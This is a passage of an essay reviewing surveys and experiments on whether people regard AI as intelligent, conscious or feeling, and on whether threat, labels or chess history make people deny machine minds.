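| Thinking: the average college professor | 30 | 29 |
| Thinking: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson | 23 | 27 |
| Thinking: Joe Biden | 51 | 17 |
| Thinking: Donald Trump | 52 | 19 |
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44 | 18 |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33 | 28 |
| Questions that need creativity | 25 | 37 |

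The margin of error is about four points, so the results for the average person, the professor and complex reasoning are close to ties. The lead for AI on facts and the lead for humans on creativity are too large to be due to chance. Many respondents who compared AI with politicians were probably judging the politicians rather than AI, since Democrats were much more likely to rate AI above Republican politicians than above Democratic ones, and Republicans did the reverse. Respondents also compared AI with themselves, and more said AI was the better thinker than said it was the worse one. People who couldn't bear a rival would be unlikely to answer this way, although it is easy to admit such a thing to a pollster.

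The question presupposed that AI thinks. Someone who believes that no machine can think would probably answer "worse" or give no opinion. Answering "worse" would put her in the same group as people who believe that AI thinks, but not very well.

Respondents may also have had different technologies in mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. About half of the adults did not use chatbots. A national average therefore combines the opinions of people who work with a language model every day with those of people who know AI mainly from films.

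In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked only about social intelligence. In April 2026 they told 200 US adults to consider the most advanced AI agents they knew of, and 63.5 per cent agreed that "Current AI agents have social intelligence". The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and half used a chatbot daily. They had also just read the researchers' definition of social intelligence. The figure is therefore not an estimate of national opinion, as the researchers acknowledge.

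Most participants gave reasons that described things an agent does, such as keeping a conversation going or noticing a person's mood. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave agents 3.95 for being pleasant and sociable but only 2.94 for acting with purpose and following their own intentions. Only two of the 200 objected that no AI could be socially intelligent, because social intelligence takes real feeling or understanding. Nearly everyone else used "intelligence" to mean competence, as the accountant with the tax plan did.

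### Intelligence without feeling

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) provides the best evidence that people grant machines intelligence while denying them feelings. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. A typical question was "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?" Ten of the states, including reasoning, deciding and intelligence, averaged 59. The other ten, including fear, guilt and pleasure, averaged 12. The same people rated both sets in one sitting, so differences between samples can't explain the gap.

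These ten states include memory and communication, which some people would also attribute to a telephone, so a rating of 59 isn't quite a judgement of general intelligence.

The participants' behaviour followed the same division. They answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, but which actually came from earlier participants, and could change their answer. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, whereas those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. At least on questions of fact, people don't seem to need to believe that a machine feels anything in order to treat it as intelligent.

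For some kinds of work, though, many people think that competence requires feeling. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Among the researchers, there was no such majority for any task. Someone who shares the public's view and then reads a novel by a machine that seems excellent has to conclude that the machine feels, that the novel is worse than it looked, or that writing a good novel does not require feeling.

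### Sentience and consciousness

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) is the longest series of polls on machine sentience. The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, runs it and asks a new national sample the same 86 questions each time. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of 1,344 adults in November 2026 thought some current AI systems were sentient. The figure was 18 per cent in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The margin of error is about three points, so there is no sign of change.

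AI systems improved greatly in those five years, so belief in their sentience evidently does not rise in step with their abilities. Belief that AI has emotions and feelings did rise between 2021 and 2023, when chatbots were new, but by 2026 it had fallen back to its 2021 level. In the 2024 survey, 38 per cent were not sure whether any sentient AI existed, and 45 per cent said that none did.

These results are hard to reconcile with *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), which describes "a growing public readiness" to see AI as conscious. Most of the studies it cites measured opinion only once, so they can't show growth. In 2024, 43 per cent of Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, compared with 33 per cent in a survey that Colombatto and Fleming had carried out 13 months earlier. The later study added the task with the countries,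 so the two are not strictly comparable.

Many reports that most people think chatbots are conscious, such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, are based on Colombatto and Fleming's survey of 300 Americans, published in 2024. The headline counts the 67 per cent who chose any rating above the bottom of a 100-point scale, which ran from ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" to clearly having them. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, gives the median rating as 16, and in the 2024 study with the countries task it was 6. Someone who chose 6 may have meant that ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious, rather than that it is slightly conscious. Counting any rating above the minimum as belief would also imply that most people think robot vacuum cleaners are conscious, since Comșa reports a 2023 study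 by Scott and colleagues in which a majority attributed at least some consciousness to one.

Dreksler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by defining subjective experience and asking for the probability that any AI system had it in 2024. They defined it as having a point of view from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among AI researchers. The mean estimates were higher, at 16 and 12 per cent, because a minority in each group gave much larger figures.

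Turing expected experts to be especially reluctant to see minds in machines. In this survey, the researchers were a little more doubtful than the public that AI has experiences now, but less inclined to rule them out for good. Their median estimate of the chance that no AI system will ever have experiences was 10 per cent, while the public's was 25. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting, whose median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that someone will create digital minds by 2030. Both surveys were about experience or minds, so they don't show whether experts are reluctant to call AI intelligent.

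The public in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system will have subjective experience by 2100. Yet participants in an experiment by Ladak and Caviola, which Caviola recounts, attributed little feeling to a very humanlike AI. They imagined an hour's video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague called Emma, who was warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a human. They then learned that Emma was an AI system and that experts unanimously agreed that she had real feelings. They still rated her feelings far below a chimpanzee's, and 70 per cent rated them below an ant's.

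Ladak and Caviola tried to make Emma more convincing. In one version participants imagined knowing her for a year, in another she was a digital copy of a human brain, and in a third she had a robotic body with skin and hair. Each change raised her rating only slightly, to at most about the level of the ant. When asked about AI in general, 44 per cent of participants said it could never have feelings, 31 per cent were unsure and 25 per cent thought it possible.

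The forecast and the responses to the story of Emma can both reflect what people think. The forecast covers every machine that anyone might build, including kinds nobody has imagined, while Emma is described as one machine whose designers set out to copy human emotion. That description gives participants a reason to suspect an imitation, as with Maudlin's fruit in the grocer's shop. But they were also told to assume that every expert had examined the question and disagreed with them, and most didn't change their minds. They may not have accepted the assumption, or they may think that expertise can't settle the question.

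Nearly all these figures describe Americans, so they may not hold elsewhere. Caviola mentions a 2008 study in which people in Australia, China and Italy all placed robots near the bottom of a scale for emotion, but it was done long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) lists a more recent survey of 122 people in Germany, which covered AI's effects on areas such as the economy and health.

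### Whether use changes minds

In YouGov's poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity. Live Science reports that more frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey also attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. Using AI may have raised these people's opinion of it, but a high opinion could also have led them to use it. A tenant who thinks AI is good at law, for example, is more likely to ask it about her lease. A third factor, such as political affiliation, could also produce both the use and the high opinion. Republicans in the poll were more likely than Democrats to use AI, to expect it to benefit society and to rate it above most of the public figures.

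*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons mislead. In late 2024 the researchers gave the AIMS questions to a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults and to 1,510 people on Prolific. The Prolific group knew AI much better, and 64 per cent of them had held a conversation with a robot or AI system, against 29 per cent of the national sample. But only 11 per cent of them thought that sentient AI existed, against 17 per cent of the national sample. When the researchers compared individuals, however, people who read and watched more about AI tended to see more of a mind in it. Some other difference between the groups must have outweighed this tendency, but the researchers could not identify it from age, income, politics or experience with AI.

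*Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports the newest AIMS results under the claim that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it. The survey can't establish that interaction causes the dislike, because it questioned different people each time and attitudes may change for other reasons, such as job losses. The national figures do count against the simple theory that familiarity by itself makes people believe in machine sentience. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in 2026. If the theory were right, belief in machine sentience should have become more common over that period, unless something else was pushing it down.

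Following the same people over time gives better evidence. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared how far opinions changed among people who used AI actively and in a baseline group, so that differences present from the start would not distort the result. Active users' ratings of the AI's empathy rose by 26 percentage points more than the baseline group's, and their attachment to it rose by 33 points more. This suggests that using a chatbot affects how people see it. Neither measure is about intelligence, though, and someone who calls a program empathetic may only mean that its replies are kind.

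Colombatto and colleagues randomised the order of tasks in their study, which created a small experiment on the same point. Participants who had already worked through 40 questions with what they took to be ChatGPT's advice rated its consciousness at 24 on average, compared with 19 among those who had not. The difference was just statistically significant on one test and inconclusive on another. Caviola describes a study he did with Allen in which people played a game and could earn more by "harming" a version of GPT-4 that described its pain and begged them to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100, though most still seemed to regard the pleading as pretence.

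A short encounter can therefore raise ratings by a few points, or lower them, as one with the faulty assistant Theta did. These studies don't show whether months of ordinary use make people think AI more intelligent. If ordinary use does have this effect, it needn't be a bias, since heavy users have seen more of what the systems can and can't do.

### Turing's forecast and the choice of words

Whether people call AI intelligent depends a good deal on the word a survey uses. Calling something "smart" implies very little. In Pauketat and colleagues' national sample, 70 per cent said they owned a smart device but only 29 per cent said they owned an AI or robotic one, so many people evidently call a thing smart without thinking of it as AI. "Thinks" is a stronger word, yet most of YouGov's respondents were willing to compare AI's thinking with a person's. The share who say yes falls to 17 per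 cent when the word is "sentient". For "conscious", the result can be a majority or a small minority, depending on whether a researcher counts everyone above the bottom of the scale or reports the median.

"Understands" is harder to compare with the other words. The closest item in these surveys, from Mathur and colleagues' study, is about whether agents understand what is ethically right and wrong. People who agreed with it also tended to call agents socially intelligent. A proper test would randomly split one sample into groups and ask each group the same question with a different word. None of these surveys did this, and some of the differences between their results must come from who answered and what choices they had.

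Turing predicted that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Opinion polls are a reasonable way to check this forecast, though they can't settle whether machines do think. He was largely right about how people would use the word. In 2026 a polling company asked the public whether AI thinks better than a former president, and most people answered as if the question made sense. It is harder to say whether people already spoke this way by 2000.

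His forecast also covered "general educated opinion", and that part has not come true. When Chen and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that language models have general intelligence, other academics contradicted them at once. The polls report results only for the whole public, so they don't show how common such resistance is among educated people. But one AIMS question comes close to measuring the contradiction a speaker should expect. Gault reports that almost 70 per cent of respondents agreed that "most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings". An American who says that a chatbot thought of a clever way to save tax will probably meet no objection, but if she adds that it felt pleased, she should expect an argument.

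## Whether feeling threatened makes people deny machine minds

The best-known experiments on how people react to news of advances in AI are five studies that Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran at Stanford University, with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the idea came to them when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. People who discussed its victories often seemed defensive and brought up what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin suspected that people change their criteria for being human when they feel their uniqueness is threatened.

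The researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and doing computations. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones. Humans came out ahead even on doing computations, which is odd because a calculator does arithmetic better than any person. Some respondents may have been defending human pride, or they may have taken "doing computations" to include knowing what to compute.

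About 800 people took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. The AI group rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree group did. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that the AI group would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential, but it did not.

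Further experiments tested other explanations, including that participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The result held up, and telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI effect", though the term usually refers to people raising their standards for intelligence after a machine succeeds. Their participants changed their view of human beings, and the experiments did not test whether they also changed their view of AI. Someone who reads about AlphaGo may decide that love matters more to being human than she had thought, and still believe that it plays Go brilliantly. She may even have no need to deny that the machine is intelligent. Hong describes a similar shift from intelligence to emotion during the 1960s.

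The change may not be due to threat, either. An article about AI may simply draw attention to whatever AI lacks, just as people who have just read about fish might be quicker to mention legs when asked what is typical of humans. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they gathered their data before ChatGPT became widely known. They leave open whether people who now use such programs routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI.

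### Jobs, safety and pride

A machine can threaten people's jobs and safety, which psychologists call a realistic threat, or their sense of being special, which they call an identity threat. Distinctiveness threat is a kind of identity threat. Realistic and identity threats could have opposite effects on whether people recognize a machine as intelligent. A translator who fears that a program will take her job usually thinks it can translate, although she may also fear that her employer will accept worse translations because they are cheaper. If she prides herself on doing what no machine can do, she has a stronger motive to deny that the program translates well.

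In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. Viewers who were told the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to human safety and resources (realistic threat) and to human uniqueness (identity threat). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this hostility statistically, and realistic threat was often the more important.

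The researchers varied what the robots could do and then measured how threatened people felt, so the experiment shows that a machine's independence alarms people, but not that alarmed people think less of the machine's mind. People may want robotics research to stop because they expect it to succeed.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* measured both how threatening people found AI and how much mind they attributed to it. Its four experiments, with 2,702 Americans in all, described a fictional assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals or that it could do neither. Those who read about the autonomous Corion rated its capacity for thinking and feeling about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also agreed slightly more that AI may harm people, by about half a point on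 a seven-point scale.

Two larger experiments varied a machine's autonomy (acting on its own) and sentience (feeling) separately. Autonomy again raised both the mind people attributed to the machine and the harm they perceived. Sentience raised attributed mind much more than autonomy did but had no effect on perceived harm, although it had increased perceived harm in a smaller experiment.

People who read about a more alarming machine credited it with far more mind. If threat easily turned into denial, they might have credited it with less. This is only weak evidence against denial, because the descriptions told people directly what Corion could do, and any denial would have had to outweigh that information. The questions about harm also did not separate danger to people from injury to their pride.

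De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked about the different threats separately in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*. In one of their six experiments, 200 people each watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then wrote about why the argument was probably true. They all then saw a picture of a humanoid robot and answered questions about it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

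| Question | Heard that robots could have minds | Heard that they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Could robots eventually have conscious minds? | 6.36 | 3.02 |
| Does this kind of robot blur the line between humans and machines? | 5.06 | 4.08 |
| Does it threaten human jobs? | 6.09 | 6.35 |
| Does it threaten human safety? | 4.21 | 4.33 |
| Would you be comfortable in a shop that employed it? | 5.11 | 3.88 |

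Believing that robots could have minds affected only the threat to distinctiveness, since the differences in the ratings for jobs and safety are small enough to be due to chance. This supports the claim that admitting a machine has a mind threatens something people value, which is one step in the argument that people refuse to admit it out of pride. But people who had heard the case for robot minds also felt more comfortable with the robot. They may not have minded blurring the line between humans and robots, since the question did not ask whether that was bad. Both groups rated the threat to jobs highest of the three.

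### Robots that seem exactly like people

De Freitas and colleagues also tested how people judge a machine that has no obvious shortcomings. They showed 201 people a picture of a woman who supposedly worked in a health shop. They told half of them that she was human and the rest that she was a robot, indistinguishable from a human and able to do everything human employees can do. Participants rated the worker from 0 to 10 on having consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The average was 7.01 for the human and 1.72 for the robot. Much of the difference was associated with the belief that the robot was not a living organism.

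In another experiment, some participants rated an employee they believed was human, then learned she was a robot and rated her again. Their second ratings were about as low as those of people who had known from the start (5.53 and 5.67, compared with 6.44 for the human). Among participants who had known from the start, only those who scored fairly high on a questionnaire about putting humans before robots (65 per cent of the sample) rated the robot below the human.

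These experiments don't establish De Freitas and colleagues' conclusion that people "deny them capabilities as it suits them". The researchers explained "indistinguishable" mainly in terms of looks, movement, conversation and work, and a person can accept all of this and still have an honest reason to think that only living things are conscious. Also, none of the four qualities is intelligence. The health-shop experiment had a separate score that combined comfort, willingness to visit and expected quality of service. It was 5.27 for the robot and 6.83 for the human, a much smaller gap than the one for consciousness and the soul.

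The last experiment gave some participants a motive to deny that robots have minds. All 519 participants read that engineers had created robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group also read that people send these robots into radioactive mines, where the radiation eventually kills them. Another read that the robots wear out and die naturally, and a third read nothing more. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far such a robot could understand that it was being harmed and contemplate its own existence. The average rating was 40 for the robots in the mines, 49 for those that wore out and 47 in the third group. Moral concern was also lower for the robots in the mines, at 35, compared with 49 and 51 in the other two groups.

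This result resembles the finding that people attribute less mind to animals they eat, and it is the most direct evidence here of motivated denial. But the motive was probably guilt, since a robot dying in a mine threatens nobody's pride or job. Participants might instead have assumed that anyone designing a robot for deadly work would leave out the ability to understand that it was dying. The scenario said the robots were mentally identical to humans, but some participants may not have fully accepted that. The ratings were also about awareness of harm, and someone who thinks the robot doesn't know it is dying may still think it is intelligent enough to be an excellent mining engineer.

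### Work labelled as AI-made

People who read a description of a robot have to imagine what it can do, but they can judge a painting or a piece of music for themselves. Researchers can also change who people think made a work without changing the work itself. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four such experiments by Kobe Millet and colleagues. Participants compared two works and were told that a human had made one and an AI system the other. In fact, the works in each pair were either both human-made or both AI-made. The participants were 206 Dutch students who heard music, two groups of British residents (298 and 404 people) who looked at paintings, and 800 British residents who looked at posters.

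In all four experiments, people felt less awe at the work labelled as AI-made. They also thought it less creative in the experiments for which Hedrih gives creativity results. In the experiment with 404 people, both paintings were AI-made, and only participants who believed strongly that creativity is uniquely human felt less awe at the one with the AI label. In the experiment with posters, the bias against AI-labelled work was larger among people who held this belief more strongly.

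Motivated denial predicts this pattern if people are attached to the belief that only humans can be creative. But a person who holds that belief will call a machine's painting uncreative simply to be consistent, even if she would be delighted to be wrong. Millet and colleagues measured the belief but did not experimentally change it, and Hedrih points out that they did not find out why people who hold it think less of AI-made art.

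People can also value a work less without thinking less of its maker's abilities. For example, someone may value a factory-made jumper less than an identical hand-knitted one without doubting that the factory's machines can knit. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people care about the effort behind a work and its connection to a human life. *Know Your Author* (2026) notes that an AI label may suggest a story took seconds to write.

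Effort probably isn't the whole explanation, though. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes Alwin de Rooij's analysis of nearly 200 results from earlier studies. De Rooij found that knowing an image is AI-generated changes even how people perceive its colour and brightness. Colour and brightness are features of the image itself, so people who see them differently are not just giving less credit for effort.

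Many of the other label studies measured trust or liking. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 people, in which participants' trust fell when they were told that AI had been used. In an older study it cites, readers preferred news articles when told that humans had written them, but rated computer-written ones more credible when they did not know the source. The 2026 paper also reports that people trust AI-written text less when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI-generated and other material. This suggests that they fear being misled, which has little to do with pride.

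Dolan (2026), in *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, reports that AI could create more emotional closeness than a human partner during deep conversations if people believed it was human. Knowing that it was a machine made them feel less connected, but a person can feel less close to a machine while fully accepting that it is intelligent.

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that bears more directly on pride. Participants rated three slogans, which the researchers attributed to either AI or humans, and reported how meaningful they found the task before and after. Those who thought AI had written the slogans came to find the task less meaningful. They may have felt that human contributions, including their own, mattered less. If so, they saw AI as a serious rival and were discouraged, rather than denying that it can write.

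Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, studied something much closer to intelligence by having participants score the logical argument in two texts on the same topic, one by AI and one by a human. The texts had no labels, but about nine in ten participants correctly guessed which was the AI's. A group of 49 people gave the human text an average of 4.20 and the AI text 3.56. Another 80 people, who had first received instruction in logical reasoning, gave the human text 3.78 and the AI text 3.46, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

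People who preferred the human text complained that the AI text lacked evidence, while people who preferred the AI text praised it for citing relevant studies. The AI had made up those studies, so some of its admirers were too generous and some of its critics were right to be unimpressed, even if they had not noticed that the studies were fake.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of AI reasoning influence how they score it. That is plausible, but the two texts did differ, and a low opinion of AI writing may come from having read a lot of it. Even if the critics were prejudiced, they needn't have felt threatened. Someone who found a chatbot illogical years ago may expect the same from a new one and not notice any improvement.

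### When people see machines and humans as more alike

Some experiments have found that people distinguish less sharply between humans and machines when machines become more like humans. If people deny machine minds to protect human uniqueness, we would expect the opposite.

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone asked people about minds before and after showing them what ChatGPT can do. According to a summary by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist who writes on Substack, the 133 participants read scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions. Afterwards they rated their own capacity to act and to feel more highly than before, but considered such capacities less unique to humans. An earlier preprint, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), reports that people also attributed more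 mind to the program after a short exposure to it.

People may have given themselves higher ratings to defend their pride, as pilyoung suggests. But they did not defend the uniqueness of humanity, which they should care about according to the theory of distinctiveness threat. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that people answer differently the second time simply because they have thought about the questions.

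This need not contradict Santoro and Monin, because the two teams asked different questions. A trait such as having a heart can be essential to being human without being unique to humans. Someone who has just seen ChatGPT solve a hard problem may concede that reasoning isn't uniquely human and also become surer that love and humour are essential to being human.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people who saw machines as more human saw other people as less human. In one experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either astonishingly good or poor at understanding emotions. They then placed AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). On average, those who read that AI was good at understanding emotions placed AI higher than the other readers did, at 41 rather than 27, and the ordinary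 person lower, at 78 rather than 83.

The same participants then read an article about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would like an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. Among those who had read that AI was good with emotions, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Kim and McGill think the first group were less troubled by the treatment of the workers because they had come to see people as a little more like machines.

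They explain this by assimilation, in which people's judgements of two things move closer together once they see them as similar. They also tested whether threat could explain it, since people who feel threatened sometimes treat others badly to regain status. In an experiment with 451 people, accounting for how threatened participants felt did not change the results.

That experiment used a video of a robot either dancing or doing parkour. Dancing made the robot seem to have more of a mind. When the description gave the robot ordinary abilities, people who saw it dance thought less of human beings than people who saw it do parkour. The result reversed when the description added X-ray and infrared vision. A superhuman robot should threaten people's pride more than an ordinary one, so threat does not easily explain the reversal. Kim and McGill suggest that people more easily treated such a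 robot as a different kind of thing and did not compare themselves with it.

In a third experiment, the most relevant to recognising intelligence, 651 people read about one of three AI services: a therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a program that made complex medical diagnoses, or one that merely summarised survey answers. Participants attributed more agency, such as thought and planning, to the therapist (4.05 out of 7) and the diagnostic program (3.81) than to the survey program (3.36), but only the therapist lowered their opinion of human beings. It would be surprising for the diagnostic program to have no such effect if most people based human worth on intelligence, as Turing thought intellectuals did.

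*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) also casts doubt on the idea that humanlike machines are threatening. It compared regular users of companion chatbots with non-users, and in both groups, people who saw the chatbots as more conscious and humanlike tended to find them less disturbing. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may be more willing to believe that it understands them.

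### Threat as a cause

A direct test of the prediction would change only how threatened people feel and then measure how intelligent they think a machine is. The table lists what the main experiments changed and what they measured.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Monin | Whether people read about advances in AI | What is essential to being human |
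| Złotowski and colleagues | Whether robots seemed autonomous | Threat, dislike and opposition to research |
| *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* | Whether an assistant was autonomous or sentient | Perceived harm, and thinking and feeling combined |
| De Freitas and colleagues, videos | Whether people heard a case for robot minds | Three kinds of threat, and comfort |
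| De Freitas and colleagues, mines | Whether robots died doing deadly work | Understanding of harm, and moral concern |
| Millet and colleagues | Whether a work had an AI or a human label | Awe and creativity |
| Kim and McGill | Whether AI seemed good with emotions | Mind in AI, and the humanness of people |

None of these experiments changed threat alone and then measured how intelligent people thought the machine was. Most changed something about the machine, and the ones that measured threat treated it as a result or a possible explanation. Cun and colleagues measured judgements of reasoning but did not try to make anyone feel threatened. Millet and colleagues came close, because creativity is part of intelligence, but they changed who people thought had made the work, which can lower a rating for reasons other than threat.

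The experiment with the mines is a good model for a direct test, because it described the same robot to everyone and changed only how people used it. Researchers could test pride in the same way, and first ask some participants to write about qualities they value in people other than intelligence, such as humour or loyalty. If wounded pride lowers ratings of a machine's intelligence, it should lower them less among these participants, because they have just reminded themselves that human worth doesn't depend on being the cleverest.

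## Whether the standard of intelligence rises each time a machine meets it

Critics have been judging clever machines in print since the 1950s, so history can show whether people raise their standards after a machine succeeds, which short experiments can't. Many AI researchers believe that they do. This is the original meaning of "the AI effect", a term that Santoro and Monin use differently.

McCorduck gave the best-known account in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. She wrote that once AI researchers solved a problem, people regularly stopped counting the solution as evidence of intelligence. She called the result an "odd paradox", because other fields absorbed the successful programs and AI researchers kept only the problems they had not yet solved.

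The shortest statement of this idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. According to Tesler's later account, he had said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Software that reads printed text or recognises speech began as AI research, and people stopped calling it AI when it became ordinary. That may be only a change of label, and researchers also avoided the label at times when it had a bad reputation. Tesler's own version is the stronger claim that people change their minds about which abilities are intelligent.

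Armer's 1960 paper quotes a remark by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, that to explain an action is to explain it away. A clever move looks impressive until someone lists the steps behind it. Each step looks simple, so people conclude that nothing intelligent happened. Applied as a general rule, this reasoning would disqualify people too, as Vannacci's test would. But an explanation can also reveal that a task is possible without the ability it seemed to need.

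### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They thought so because the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, far too many for any machine to check, so a winning machine would apparently need good judgement about which moves to consider. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

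IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. For each move it could make, it searched through Kasparov's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for several moves ahead. It scored the position at the end of each line on such things as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then worked backwards, on the assumption that Kasparov would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. If one move could lead to a score of +3 or −5, depending on his reply, and another to +1 or 0, Deep Blue would choose the second, because the lowest score that move could lead to was 0.

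Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second and skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice. Its engineers had worked with grandmasters to write the rules it used to score positions. It could not play other games, such as draughts, or hold a conversation.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won one game of an earlier match that Kasparov went on to win, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as it could fly without flapping wings. A year later McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, writing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.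 The two men agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about whether finding a good move was enough to count as thought, as McDermott held, or whether the move had to be found in a certain way.

Kasparov had more to lose than either of them. After the 1996 match he wrote in *Time* magazine that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table", and in 1997 he found one of Deep Blue's games so humanlike that he suspected a person had intervened. In 2010 he wrote that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Wounded pride doesn't explain why he credited the machine with intelligence when the defeats were fresh, though it might explain the later remark. By 2010 he had also seen chess programs on ordinary computers beat grandmasters, mostly by the same kind of search.

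### When changing one's mind is rational

Hofstadter did what the AI effect predicts, and a simple calculation shows why he may have been right. Suppose that before the match someone thinks a chess machine has a 10 per cent chance of being generally intelligent. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a narrow machine, which is good only at chess, a 1 per cent chance.

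Imagine 1,000 machines that fit her beliefs. A hundred have general intelligence, and 50 of those win. The other 900 are narrow, and nine of those win. That makes 59 winners, of which 50 have general intelligence, so after seeing a machine win she should be about 85 per cent confident that it has general intelligence:

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

She then learns how Deep Blue works, and realises that a specialised search program can also win with probability 0.5. If 450 of the 900 narrow machines win, there are 500 winners, and the 50 with general intelligence are a tenth of them. Her confidence should return to 10 per cent. She has corrected a mistake about what narrow machines can do, though an observer might accuse her of moving the goalposts because she lowered her estimate after the machine succeeded. Block made a similar point about conversation using an imaginary and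 impossible look-up table, whereas Deep Blue was a real machine.

How far she should lower her estimate depends on what she learns. If she learns that narrow machines win with probability 0.05, her confidence should fall from 85 to about 53 per cent, not all the way back to 10. She also has no reason to think less of human chess champions, since none of them can examine millions of positions a second.

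Her change of mind would be suspicious if she had learned nothing new about the method. Someone who still believes that narrow machines almost never win, but goes back to 10 per cent after the match, is responding to something other than the evidence. A new standard that most people would fail is also suspicious, because nearly everyone agrees that most people are intelligent. Neither sign proves that the motive is pride, since people can also be careless about probabilities or standards, but both are easier to check than someone's feelings. The imitation game mostly passes the first check, because judges who watched machines win learned that slang and small talk could matter more than knowledge.

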